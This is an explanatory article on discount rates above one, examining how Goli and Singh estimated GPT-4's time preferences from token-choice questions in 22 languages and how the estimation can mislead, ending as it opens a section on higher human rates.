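# Discount rates above one in large language models, and what they say about the models' preferences

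## What a discount rate above one means

A discount rate measures how much extra someone wants in return for waiting. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then calculated the discount rate its answers implied. When they asked for only its choice, the rate was above one (more than 100% a year) in all 22 languages they tried, while the human studies they cited for comparison all found rates below one.

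A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to compute the probability of each possible next piece of text. A prompt is the text a user gives it to answer or continue. Sampling means picking the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "option 1" on one run and "option 2" on another. An experimenter who repeats a question therefore measures how often the model gives each answer, and has to estimate the discount rate from those proportions.

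### Rates and factors

The yearly discount rate, δ, is the extra return that makes a year's wait just acceptable. For someone with δ = 0.25, $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year are equally good. The discount factor is the value today of one dollar that arrives a year from now. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the evidence on how people trade off present and future, gives the conversion as factor = 1/(1 + δ).

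| Discount rate δ (per year) | As a percentage | Yearly discount factor | Amount in a year that equals $1,000 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| –0.06 | –6% | 1.06 | $940 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.95 | $1,050 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.80 | $1,250 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 200% | 0.33 | $3,000 |

At a discount rate of one, money has to double within a year to be worth the wait. The formula has no threshold at this rate. The discount factor is one half at δ = 1 and keeps shrinking as δ rises, to 0.1 at δ = 9, but it never reaches zero.

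A discount rate of one is still a convenient threshold. Experimenters often show people a list of offers in which the later payment grows from row to row, and they try to choose the payments so that nobody would wait in the first rows and everybody would wait in the last. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) measured the discount rates of 413 Danish adults in *Discounting Behavior*. They suggest that yearly returns of more than 100 percentage points will generally be large enough for the last rows. Someone with a rate above one turns down offers that the designers of such lists expect practically anyone to take.

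That makes the rate high, but not irrational. A tenant who will lose the flat this week without $1,000 has a good reason to refuse $2,000 next year, and so does anyone who doubts that the $2,000 will ever arrive. It is easier to argue that a high rate is a mistake when the person can borrow. If a bank lends at 20%, the person can choose the $2,000, borrow $1,000 today, repay $1,200 when the $2,000 arrives, and end up $800 better off than if they had taken the $1,000. Frederick and colleagues point out that when people can easily borrow and lend, their choices between sums of money should reflect the market interest rate, not their patience. In practice, people's choices usually imply rates far above market rates, so many people must be ignoring the option to borrow, or weighing something else, such as the risk that comes with delay.

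For this reason, Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting from time preference. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a later reward, including uncertainty. Time preference means wanting the same satisfaction sooner merely because it is sooner. A measured δ of 2 shows heavy discounting in the broad sense, but it doesn't show how much of that is time preference, which is hard to determine even for people.

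A rate above one, which describes someone strongly impatient, is also easy to confuse with a *factor* above one, which means nearly the opposite. A factor above one corresponds to a negative rate, meaning that the person would rather have the reward later and would even give something up for the delay. This can happen because people sometimes enjoy looking forward to a reward and put it off for that reason. One of the studies that Frederick and colleagues tabulate has a lowest estimate of –6%, with a factor of 1.06.

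The notation makes the confusion worse. Economists often use δ for the discount factor, as *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) does. A reader who knows that review and sees "δ above one" in the GPT-4 result could mistakenly conclude that the model preferred to wait.

They also define the rate differently, as minus the natural logarithm of the factor. The two definitions give similar results when rates are small. A factor of 0.95 gives 0.053 by the formula 1/factor – 1 and 0.051 by the logarithm. But a factor of 0.5 gives 1 and 0.69, and a logarithmic rate of one corresponds to δ = 1.72. Cohen and colleagues mention a third expression, 1 – factor, as an approximation to the logarithm. On that scale, no positive factor can give a rate as high as one. On the scale that Goli and Singh use, a rate of 200% means a loss of two thirds. It seems absurd if the rate is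 read as the share of value lost to delay, because nothing can lose more than all its value.

### How choices bracket a rate

Researchers can't observe a discount rate directly, so they infer it from choices between a sooner option and a later one. *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models* (Doyle, 2013) treats the rate as a threshold. A person takes the later option if its rate of return exceeds their discount rate, and otherwise takes the sooner one. From each choice, researchers can then tell whether the person's discount rate is above or below the return offered for waiting.

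A single choice only puts a bound on a person's discount rate, δ. Huffman, Maurer and Mitchell (2019), in *Time discounting and economic decision-making in the older population*, asked Americans aged 70 and over to imagine choosing between $100 today and $154 in twelve months. Someone who takes the $100 turns down a return of 54%, so their δ is at least 0.54. The survey then offered a larger later sum to those who took the $100 and a smaller one to those who chose to wait.

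Suppose a respondent refuses the $154 and is then offered $200 (this and the later amounts are invented for the example). If the respondent refuses again, δ is at least 1. If they then choose to wait for $250, δ is between 1 and 1.5. Refusing $225 narrows the range to between 1.25 and 1.5, so four questions have located the rate to within 0.25.

*Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), an introduction to these methods, calls this a staircase design. The alternative is the fixed list already described, where the researcher looks for the row at which a person switches from the sooner payment to the later one. In both designs, the offers limit which rates the researcher can measure. If the most generous offer pays 80% a year, people with δ = 0.9 and δ = 5 give identical answers, and any rate above one appears in the results only as "0.8 or more".

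Getting from the switching point to a discount rate also requires assumptions. Those listed by Huffman and colleagues include that a second $100 is worth as much to the person as the first, that people treat money on a given date as if it were spending on that date, and that they trust the payment to arrive. Cohen and colleagues say more bluntly that the choices directly give a required rate of return, an observed point of indifference, which need not be a feature of anybody's preferences. Economists still use the term "elicited preference" for a preference inferred from a set of answers. The term is harmless as long as readers don't take it to mean that something stable underlies the answers.

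### A rate needs a period

A discount rate of one is meaningful only with a unit of time. It corresponds to a discount factor of 0.5 per period, whether the period is a year or a day. At a rate of one per year, $1,000 next year is worth $500 today. At a rate of one per day, $1,000 tomorrow is worth $500 today, $1,000 in ten days is worth about 98 cents, and $1,000 next year is worth far less than a cent.

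To compare rates over different delays, researchers annualize them by finding the yearly rate that, with compounding, would produce the observed return. At a yearly rate δ, an amount grows by a factor of (1 + δ)^(d/12) over d months. Goli and Singh used this formula to set the later rewards in their experiment, where the sooner reward was always 1,000 tokens. At a yearly rate of 100%, the matching later reward is 1,059 tokens after one extra month, 1,189 after three, 2,000 after twelve and 8,000 after thirty-six. So a chooser with δ just above one turns down a doubling when the wait is a year, and an extra 59 tokens on 1,000 when the wait is a month. The second refusal looks much less strange than the first, although both reflect the same rate under constant discounting.

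Annualized discount rates become enormous when the delay is very short. In one example, Cohen and colleagues use a choice between $20 today and $30 in seven days, which many people might find about equal. That is a return of 50% in a week, which compounds over a year to a δ of about 1.5 billion. The figure is so large because the formula assumes the same impatience in every week of the year, so it shouldn't be read as a description of how the person feels about next year.

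The compounding interval can determine whether an annual discount rate is above or below one. Huffman and colleagues report their rates with half-yearly compounding, and the highest rate their questions could record is 0.93. With annual compounding, the answers that produce this rate would give (1 + 0.465)² – 1, or about 1.15. Anyone comparing two studies by whether their rates exceed one has to check the compounding intervals first.

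### Three forms of discounting

Annualizing takes for granted that a person discounts every month at the same rate. That is one assumption among several. Three forms account for most of the literature, and each gives the factor D(t) for a reward that arrives after a delay t:

- Exponential: D(t) = 1/(1 + δ)^t, with t in years.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + k × t), with t usually in days and k the hyperbolic rate per day.
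- Quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β/(1 + δ)^t for any later date, with t in years and β between 0 and 1.

Under exponential discounting the rate is constant, so a person's plans don't change as time passes, whatever the value of δ. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will still prefer $110 the next day to $100 immediately when the 30 days have passed. A person with a constant rate of 300% is extremely impatient but consistent, which is another reason not to treat a rate of one as the limit of rationality. Cheung adds that differences in exponential discounting predict who makes short-sighted choices in general, but not temptation or trouble with self-control, which require some form of inconsistency.

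Under hyperbolic discounting, a person has no single annualized rate, because discounting is steepest over short delays. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days and yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, a pattern that hyperbolic discounting can produce. If k is 1/365 per day (about 0.0027), the discount factor over one year is 0.5 and the annualized rate is exactly one. The same k gives an annualized rate of about 1.6 over 30 days and about 0.27 over ten years, so whether this person's rate is above one depends on which delay the experimenter asks about.

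An early questionnaire by the economist Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, shows a similar decline in people's answers. The median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. The review gives the implied yearly rates as 345%, 120% and 19%, with continuous compounding. These correspond to δ values of roughly 31, 2.3 and 0.21, so the human respondents' discount rates were above one for the one-month and one-year delays.

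The quasi-hyperbolic form puts all the extra impatience into the step between now and later. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, a reward a year away is multiplied by 0.67, which alone would suggest a yearly rate of 50%. Over one month, the same parameters give an annualized rate of about 7,500%. Between any two future dates, β applies to both rewards and cancels, leaving a rate of 5%. Experimenters who want to keep this effect out of their estimates therefore delay the sooner payment too. Goli and Singh did so by always placing the sooner reward one month away. They then fitted the exponential form to GPT-4's choices, with a single yearly δ for each language covering waits from one month to three years.

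## The GPT-4 experiment that produced rates above one

Goli and Singh wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for people in market research. Companies pay people to answer surveys about what they would choose, and a model that gave the same answers would cost much less. Choices over time suited the test because economists had decades of measurements of human discount rates to compare with the model's. Such choices also come up in mortgages, investments and insurance, which a model might recommend.

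The first version of *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, from May 2023, covered only GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was added later, and *Marketing Science* published the finished article in 2024. Its abstract describes GPT-4's discount rates as "considerably larger than those found in humans". The February 2024 preprint has the detailed figures.

### The questions

Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number of tokens later. The extra wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months, and the later sum grew at a yearly rate of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200%. The 63 combinations gave later sums from 1,004 tokens (5% for one month) to 27,000 (200% for three years). Goli and Singh asked the models all 63 questions in each of 22 languages, including English, Mandarin, Hindi, Estonian and Malay. They used tokens to avoid differences in currency between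 languages, and tried dollars and kroner in separate runs.

The model keeps no memory of a conversation, so each request sent through OpenAI's programming interface must include the whole conversation so far. The sender can rewrite the model's earlier replies before sending them back, and Goli and Singh did so. Their opening prompt told the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens, to wait for a question, and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". GPT sometimes replied that it was ready, and sometimes that, as an AI language model, it had no preferences. Goli and Singh replaced the reply with one they had written, in which the model agrees to be a participant and to choose one of the two options, and then asked the actual question. They started a new conversation for every answer so that no answer could influence another.

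The pre-written reply makes refusals rarer, but it also affects what the data describe. Goli and Singh say that they sample choices conditional on GPT agreeing to take part. Because the pre-written reply supplies that agreement, a run in which the model would otherwise have said that it had no preferences counts like any other.

GPT-3.5 also tends to pick whichever option comes first, so the sooner reward was option 1 in half of the questions and option 2 in the other half. A model that always picked the first option would therefore choose the later reward 50% of the time. This habit can move the share of later choices closer to one half, but it can't explain a share far below that.

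They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1, so that answers were drawn from the model's computed probabilities unaltered. They collected 100 answers from GPT-3.5 for each combination and language, 138,600 in total. GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much and had tighter usage limits, so they collected only 10 for each combination and language with each of two prompts, or 13,860 per prompt.

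The experiment used two prompts. The standard prompt asks GPT-4 only for its choice, while the reasoning prompt asks it to think step by step before choosing. Goli and Singh call the second method "chain-of-thought conjoint". In conjoint analysis, a marketing method, people choose between options with varying features, and the researcher works out from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Here the features are the amount and the date.

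### Why GPT-3.5 has no discount rate

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about equally often whether it offered 5% a year or 200%, so its low overall share of 22% may not reflect strong impatience. When Goli and Singh compared answers within the same language and delay, each extra 1,000 tokens in the later reward raised the chance of waiting by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1 points. On that estimate, raising the three-year offer from 1,157 tokens to 27,000 would add less than three points to that chance, and the true effect could easily be zero.

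Because higher returns didn't make waiting more likely, there was no switching point to locate, and Goli and Singh estimated no rate for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's choices did depend on the length of the wait. It chose the later reward in about 30% of cases when the extra wait was six months or less, and in about 12% when it was a year or more. In the May 2023 version, Goli and Singh treated this drop as a further sign that the model didn't discount like a person, since the yearly interest rates were the same at every delay. The drop is weaker evidence than the model's disregard for the size of the reward, because ordinary discounting with some randomness can explain the drop but not the disregard. Suppose someone with a yearly discount rate of 200% sometimes makes mistakes and is offered 50% a year. To wait one month, they would need 1,096 tokens and are offered 1,034, which is close enough to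 get wrong. To wait three years, they would need 27,000 and are offered 3,375. They will make fewer mistakes on the second question, so they will choose the later reward less often when the delay is long.

To check whether GPT-3.5 could tell which number was larger, Goli and Singh had it choose between 1,000 tokens and a sum between 1,041 and 7,376, with both rewards arriving on the same date. GPT-3.5 picked the larger sum 74% of the time, and that share rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every 1,000 tokens added to the gap. So the amounts did affect its choices, but only when the dates matched.

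Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A strictly lexicographic chooser would take the earlier reward and, if the dates were the same, always take the larger one. But GPT-3.5 passed up the larger amount in about a quarter of same-date choices. The fitted line predicts that it would still take 1,000 tokens over 7,376 on the same day about one time in five. Goli and Singh allow for this with a looser definition, under which the amounts must have no effect on the choice when the dates differ and some effect when they match. GPT-3.5 meets that definition, though it would be plainer to say that it usually picked the earlier date and was poor at comparing amounts.

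### The rates for GPT-4

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time, less often than GPT-3.5. But it did so more often when the interest rate was higher, so its answers could be used to estimate a discount rate. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, and this share rose faster as the interest rate increased.

Goli and Singh estimated a rate from these choices by fitting a model with two unknowns, the discount rate δ and a noise parameter μ, which measures how loosely choices follow the difference in value between the options. They estimated δ for each language and also pooled the languages into two groups, according to whether the grammar marks the future weakly or strongly. The last column below converts their intervals into tokens.

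| Prompt | Future-tense marking | 95% interval for δ | Tokens in 37 months that equal 1,000 in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Weak | 1.715 to 1.948 | 20,000 to 25,600 |
| Standard | Strong | 1.948 to 2.210 | 25,600 to 33,100 |
| Reasoning | Weak | 1.206 to 1.367 | 10,700 to 13,300 |
| Reasoning | Strong | 1.301 to 1.470 | 12,200 to 15,100 |

A discount rate of 2 is in the middle of the standard-prompt results. At that rate, the sum needed to make up for a delay triples each year, so 1,000 tokens in one month are worth as much as 27,000 tokens in 37 months. GPT-4 faced this choice, the most generous one in the experiment, and a fitted rate of 2 implies that it would choose each option half the time.

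No question offered more than 200% a year (a rate of 2), so the standard-prompt estimates are close to the limit of what the design can measure, and one interval extends past it. A perfectly consistent chooser with any rate above 2 would have taken the sooner reward every time. The fitted model can estimate a rate near 2 only by using the variation in GPT-4's answers. The data therefore support a rate well above one more strongly than any exact figure around two.

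The reasoning prompt lowered the estimates by about a third. Over three years, it roughly halved the sum that would make GPT-4 wait. But all the pooled rates remained above one. Goli and Singh write in their abstract that the reasoning prompt can "mitigate, but does not eliminate" the discrepancy with human responses.

Asking GPT-4 to think first lowered δ by between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the payoffs and dates stayed the same. Goli and Singh note that introspection changes people's decisions too, and suggest that the instruction may act as a kind of priming. Even so, anyone quoting "GPT-4's discount rate" from this experiment has to say which prompt produced it.

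### Differences between languages

Languages differ in how strictly they require speakers to mark the future. In German, "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino" ("I go to the cinema tomorrow") is an ordinary way to talk about a plan, while English generally needs "will" or "going to". The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of languages with weak marking, such as German and Mandarin, save more and plan further ahead. Goli and Singh used Chen's classification, which gave them 10 languages with weak marking and 12 with strong marking. Both models were more patient in the languages with weak marking.

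For GPT-4 with the standard prompt, the two intervals touch at 1.948. The groups differ by about 0.25, give or take 0.18 if the two estimates are independent. With the reasoning prompt, the intervals overlap, and the same calculation gives a difference of 0.10, give or take 0.12, so the groups may not differ.

The variation within each group is a bigger problem for the grammatical explanation. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian, and GPT-3.5 chose it 37.2% and 6.6% of the time. Languages also differ in other ways that could matter, such as how much text the model learned from and how the question reads in translation. With only 22 languages, a few unusual ones can make the groups differ by chance.

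GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 23.2% of the time in languages with weak marking and 20.4% in the others, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. Goli and Singh report a standard error of 0.7 points for this gap, but they computed it by grouping answers to the same question in the same language, which doesn't allow for differences between whole languages. Their regressions imply that the share of later choices varied from language to language with a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation, randomly splitting the 22 languages into groups of 10 and 12 would produce a gap of at least 2.8 points roughly four times in ten. The grammar may have an effect, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

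The ranking of the languages also changed with the method. Goli and Singh expected some change when GPT-4 reasoned before choosing. They found it more worrying that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked the languages differently under the same standard prompt, and they present this as a warning to researchers who want to elicit preferences from such models.

### The reasons GPT-4 wrote down

The reasoning prompt also produced thousands of written explanations. Goli and Singh sorted them with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, and treats each text as a mixture of topics. The method returns only lists of words, so researchers have to name the topics themselves. Of the four topics it found, one contained words like "risk" and "uncertainty", and another contained "urgent", "need" and "immediate". The other two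 both contained "invest", and Goli and Singh merged them into a topic they called investment and opportunity cost, meaning what the chooser could do with the tokens in the meantime.

As the interest rate rose, GPT-4 wrote less about opportunity cost and more about urgent needs, while the share for risk stayed flat. This makes sense, because being able to invest the 1,000 tokens elsewhere is a fair reason to refuse 5% a year but a poor reason to refuse 200%, while someone who needs the tokens next month might refuse either. As the delay grew, GPT-4 wrote more about risk, which also makes sense because more can go wrong in three years than in one month. It wrote less about opportunity cost and about as much as before on urgency.

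These shares cover all the explanations, including those that ended in a decision to wait. GPT-4 waited more often at high interest rates, so some of the change in topics may reflect different choices rather than new reasons for the same choice.

GPT-4 also wrote about different topics in the two groups of languages. Relative to the average, it wrote about risk 21% less in the languages with strong marking, about opportunity cost 14% more, and about urgency 8% less. Goli and Singh suggest from this that the difference in patience may come mainly from attitudes to risk and uncertainty. But GPT-4 was less patient in the languages with strong marking, so if worries about risk had kept it from waiting, it should have written more about risk in those languages. Opportunity cost fits the results better, since GPT-4 wrote more about it where it was less willing to wait.

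The top twenty words for the risk topic include an odd one, "chip", which is probably a translation of "token" from one of the other languages. If so, the reward may not have meant quite the same thing in every language, even though the experiment used tokens to keep it constant.

### What Goli and Singh concluded

Goli and Singh do not recommend inferring preferences from GPT's answers. The estimates changed too much with the model and the prompt, and they write that direct elicitation "could be misleading". They see more use in GPT's written reasons, as a source of hypotheses to test on people. For example, the reasons mentioned risk more at long delays, so a researcher might check whether people also think more about risk when the wait is longer. In a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024),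 Goli repeats the warning about using language models "in place of human respondents". That warning is about predicting what people would choose. The experiment wasn't designed to settle whether the answers express a preference of GPT-4's own.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) also found that every model it covered discounted more steeply than humans, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. More recent models can discount less steeply than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), versions of Qwen, Gemini and Claude all did so on a standard questionnaire.

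The original experiment is now hard to repeat on the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that Goli and Singh used. Their published article comes with replication files, so other researchers can still fit different choice models to the answers GPT-4 gave in 2023.

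## How choices are turned into a rate, and where the estimate can go wrong

To estimate a discount rate from GPT-4's answers, Goli and Singh had to assume a rule that links δ to the chance of choosing the later reward, then find the δ that makes the observed answers most likely. The rule is common in economics, but it also produces very high rates from some habits of choice that have little to do with patience.

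### The formula

The rule starts from discounted values. At a yearly rate δ, a reward of r tokens in t months is worth

V = r/(1 + δ)^(t/12)

today, if value is proportional to the number of tokens. A perfectly consistent chooser would always take the option with the larger V. GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so the rule has to produce a probability:

P(later) = V_later^(1/μ) / (V_later^(1/μ) + V_sooner^(1/μ))

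A chooser almost always picks the more valuable option when the noise parameter μ is close to zero, and picks nearly at random when μ is very large. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) fitted the same form to the choices of 58 students and estimated μ at 0.085. At that level, a student choosing between two options picks the one worth 10% more about 75% of the time.

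Dividing P(later) by P(sooner) gives the odds of waiting, which are (V_later/V_sooner)^(1/μ). In the GPT-4 experiment, the later reward was 1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12) tokens, where i is the yearly interest on offer and d the extra wait in months. The sooner reward's 1,000 tokens and one-month delay appear in both values and cancel, so the ratio of the values is [(1 + i)/(1 + δ)]^(d/12). Taking logarithms gives

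log-odds of choosing later = (1/μ) × (d/12) × ln[(1 + i)/(1 + δ)]

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean the sooner reward is more likely to be chosen. The right-hand side is zero when i = δ, so the estimated δ is the interest rate at which GPT-4 would choose each option half the time.

The formula also predicts how choices change with the delay. For a one-year wait, an invented chooser with δ = 1 and μ = 0.5 takes the later reward 28% of the time at 25% interest and 69% of the time at 200%. For a three-year wait, the figures are 6% and 92%. For a one-month wait, they are 48% and 52%, because a month's interest hardly changes the values.

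To estimate δ and μ, a computer tries many pairs of values. For each pair, the formula gives a probability for each of GPT-4's answers, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood. If GPT-4 waited in three out of ten answers to a question, that question adds 3 × ln P + 7 × ln(1 – P) to the sum, where P is the formula's probability of waiting. This is largest when P = 0.3. The best estimate is the pair with the highest log-likelihood across all the questions. Two numbers can't match the answers to 63 questions exactly, and δ alone doesn't show how closely the best pair fits them.

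### Rates beyond the highest offer

Suppose a chooser facing a one-year wait takes the later reward 5% of the time at 5% interest and 35% of the time at 200% (these numbers are invented too). The log-odds are −2.94 and −0.62. Under the formula, log-odds plotted against ln(1 + i) form a straight line, so these two points determine it. The line reaches zero at ln(1 + i) = 1.38, which gives a δ of about 2.97.

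The 297% estimate is an extrapolation, because the experimenter never offered this chooser a rate that high. Small changes in the answers also change the estimate a lot. If the chooser had waited 40% of the time at the top offer instead of 35%, δ would be 2.55, and at 30% it would be 3.58.

The estimate also depends on the rule used to convert values into choice probabilities. In another common version, the log-odds are proportional to the difference between the two values instead of the logarithm of their ratio. This version can match the same 5% and 35% exactly, but it gives a δ of 2.52. If the chooser had waited less than half the time at 100% interest and more than half the time at 200%, both versions would have given a δ between 1 and 2.

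The ratio version is the better choice for rates this high. When even the sooner reward is a month away, a very high δ shrinks both values, and the difference between them, towards zero. The difference version then predicts that a more impatient chooser will wait *more* often. For a three-year wait at 5% interest, this starts at a δ of about 2.5, not far above the estimates for GPT-4.

Experimenters can avoid extrapolating by offering higher interest rates. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, offered students annual rates of up to about 1,300%. Andreoni and colleagues offered up to 4,276%, in a choice between $11 today and $20 in five weeks. When they treated value as proportional to the amount, they estimated a discount rate of 1.02 (102%), well within the range they offered. Both maximum rates use quarterly compounding.

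No offer in the GPT-4 experiment exceeded 200% interest, so extrapolation affects the standard-prompt estimates. It matters less for the claim that the rate is above one (100%). If GPT-4 chose the later reward less than half the time at 100% interest, its halfway point was above 100%, regardless of the curve fitted to its other answers.

### A lean toward the sooner option

The formula attributes all reluctance to wait to discounting. But a language model might favor the earlier date for some reason unconnected with the amounts, for instance because its training text usually paired questions of this kind with the impatient answer. A fixed lean of this sort subtracts a constant, c, from the log-odds:

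log-odds of choosing later = (1/μ) × (d/12) × ln[(1 + i)/(1 + δ)] – c

The chance of waiting is now one half when 1 + i = (1 + δ) × e^(12μc/d), where c is the lean and d is the wait in months. Anyone who ignores the lean will mistake this i for the discount rate. For example, if the true rate is 10%, the lean is 2 and μ = 0.5, then 1 + i for a one-year wait is 1.1 × e, or 2.99, so the apparent rate is about 199%. A fairly patient chooser with a fixed lean would get almost the same estimated δ as GPT-4 did with the standard prompt.

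In this example, the lean toward the sooner reward multiplies the later reward needed for an even choice by 2.72, whether the wait is a month or three years. Over three years, that factor adds a moderate amount to the yearly rate, but when the wait is one month, annualizing raises it to the twelfth power.

The table compares this chooser with a second invented one, who has no lean and a true δ of 2. I set the second chooser's μ at 0.11, which reproduces GPT-4's overall share of later choices with the standard prompt (16%). The shares are averages over the experiment's seven interest rates.

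| Extra wait | Lean: tokens needed for an even choice | Lean: apparent yearly rate | Lean: share of later choices | True δ of 2: share of later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,740 | about 18 million % | 13% | 38% |
| 6 months | 2,851 | 713% | 17% | 11% |
| 12 months | 2,990 | 199% | 23% | 8% |
| 36 months | 3,618 | 54% | 49% | 7% |

As the wait grows, the chooser with a fixed bias against the later reward picks it more often, because the interest builds up while the bias stays the same. The chooser with a high discount rate picks it less often, because three years of discounting at 200% outweigh nearly everything on offer. Estimating a separate rate for each delay would therefore show whether the choices reflected a fixed bias. Goli and Singh's pooled rates combine all nine delays, so they can't show which pattern GPT-4 followed.

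Hyperbolic discounting also produces rates that rise as the wait gets shorter, so such a rise doesn't prove there is a lean. The size of the rise distinguishes the two. With k = 1/365 per day and the same dates as in the GPT-4 experiment, a hyperbolic chooser has an apparent rate of about 56% for a three-year wait and 143% for a one-month wait. That chooser needs 1,077 tokens to wait the extra month, while the chooser with the lean needs 2,740.

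Putting the sooner reward a month away doesn't remove a lean either, because a lean favors whichever date comes first.

There is some evidence that people make a similar fixed deduction for delay. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, asked 27 students how much money today they would value as much as $10 to $100 arriving three days to six months later. The students' implied discount rates were high, and fell as the delay or the amount grew. A fixed cost, about $4 on average, subtracted from any delayed payment best described their answers.

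A fixed cost of $4 on any delayed payment can produce a very high estimated discount rate when the payment is small and the delay is short. With no other discounting, it makes $10 in a month worth $6 today, which annualizes to about 46,000%, and $100 in six months worth $96 today, or about 9% a year. Once Benhabib and colleagues allowed for this cost, they could no longer tell whether several of the students discounted exponentially or hyperbolically.

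The students' cost is only loosely similar to the lean. It is a fixed sum of money, so it matters less for larger rewards, while the lean multiplies the required reward by the same factor at any size. The cost may also be uncommon among people. Andersen and colleagues tested for a fixed cost in their sample of Danish adults and found no evidence of one.

### Rules that ignore the amounts

If someone always takes the earlier reward, no finite discount rate fits their choices best. Raising the rate, δ, from 5 to 50, or from 50 to 5,000, makes their answers more likely every time, so the log-likelihood has no peak. A program searching for the peak will still stop somewhere, and may print the last value it tried as if it were an estimate.

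A chooser who ignores the amounts but answers with some randomness is harder to spot, and the fit can give it a discount rate that doesn't describe it. Suppose the true chance of waiting is about 22% at every interest rate, but in one set of answers to the one-year questions the share happens to be 22% at 5% interest and 22.5% at 200%. The line through these two points is almost flat and reaches zero at a δ of about 10^20. If the two shares were swapped, the line would slope the wrong way, giving a negative μ and a δ of almost exactly –100%.

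GPT-3.5 behaved much like this, and Goli and Singh tested for it before deciding not to estimate a rate. They call a choice rule "proper" if raising the later reward, while keeping the dates and the sooner reward the same, makes waiting more likely. Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting all meet this condition. If a chooser's answers don't meet it, no rate from any of these forms describes them.

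Comparing answers within a single delay is important because, in this experiment, the largest rewards came with the longest waits, and GPT-3.5 waited less often when the wait was long. When Goli and Singh left the delay out of the calculation, each extra 1,000 tokens seemed to lower the chance of waiting by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.1. The effect disappeared when they compared answers within the same language and delay.

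### Checking that a rate exists

The simplest check on a price list is whether the chooser switches only once. *On Measuring Time Preferences* dropped six of its 64 students because their answers weren't enough to estimate every quantity in the study. Five had switched back and forth in a list of gambles, and one had made the same extreme choice throughout a task about dividing money between two dates.

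Even a single clean switch leaves a wide range of possible discount rates. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which a language model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week. The model took the earlier payment at 20, 19, 18 and 17 cents, and switched to the later one at 16. Its discount factor for the three weeks was therefore between 0.80 and 0.85, which annualizes to a δ between about 16 and 47. Because the list had only one delay, the choices are consistent with either steep discounting or a fixed deduction of three or four cents for any wait.

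The model's written explanation doesn't help much. It describes the earlier payment as coming "one week earlier", when the gap was three weeks.

More recent models can fail these checks too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a payment today and a larger one later (about $25, $55 or $85), and measured how often they waited at each combination of delay and premium. An ordinary discounter waits more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern, so a discount rate fitted to their answers would be a poor measure of their preferences.

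A discount rate that fits one set of questions well may not fit another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* treats fitting a discount function as one part of describing a model, along with testing whether the function is stable across contexts and making a comparison with people.

GPT-4's choices responded to the interest rate, so its δ isn't purely an artefact of the formula. But the chooser with the lean in the table also responds to interest, and its true rate is only 10%. GPT-4 was therefore trading tokens against time to some degree, though its response to interest doesn't establish how much of a δ around two comes from discounting.

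Existing data could largely separate discounting from a fixed lean toward one option. The effect of discounting grows with the length of the wait and the lean doesn't, so an experiment with several delays can estimate both. Anyone with Goli and Singh's replication files could add the lean to the formula as a third unknown, c, and see how far δ falls.

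## Are human discount rates below one?

They are in the studies that Goli and Singh cite for comparison with GPT-4. Those are two studies by Shelley and one each by Maital and Maital, Pender, Hesketh, Harrison and colleagues, and Andersen and colleagues. Frederick and colleagues list six of the seven in their review, with these figures:

| Study | Reward | Payment | Delays | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
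| Maital and Maital | Money and coupons | Hypothetical | 1 year | 70% |
| Shelley (1993) | Money | Hypothetical | 6 months to 4 years | 8% to 27% |
| Shelley (1994) | Money | Hypothetical | 6 months to 2 years | 4% to 22% |
| Pender | Rice | Real | 7 months to 2 years | 26% to 69% |
| Hesketh | Money | Hypothetical | 6 months to 4 years | 4% to 36% |
| Harrison and colleagues | Money | Real | 1 to 37 months | 28% |

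The study by Andersen and colleagues dates from 2008, after the review, and Goli and Singh give its rate as 25.2%. So all seven studies found rates below 100%, as Goli and Singh report. Because of these figures, they considered offers of up to 200% a year high enough for GPT-4.

Seven studies are a small part of a large literature, though, and the rest of it contains many higher rates.

### Higher rates in other studies

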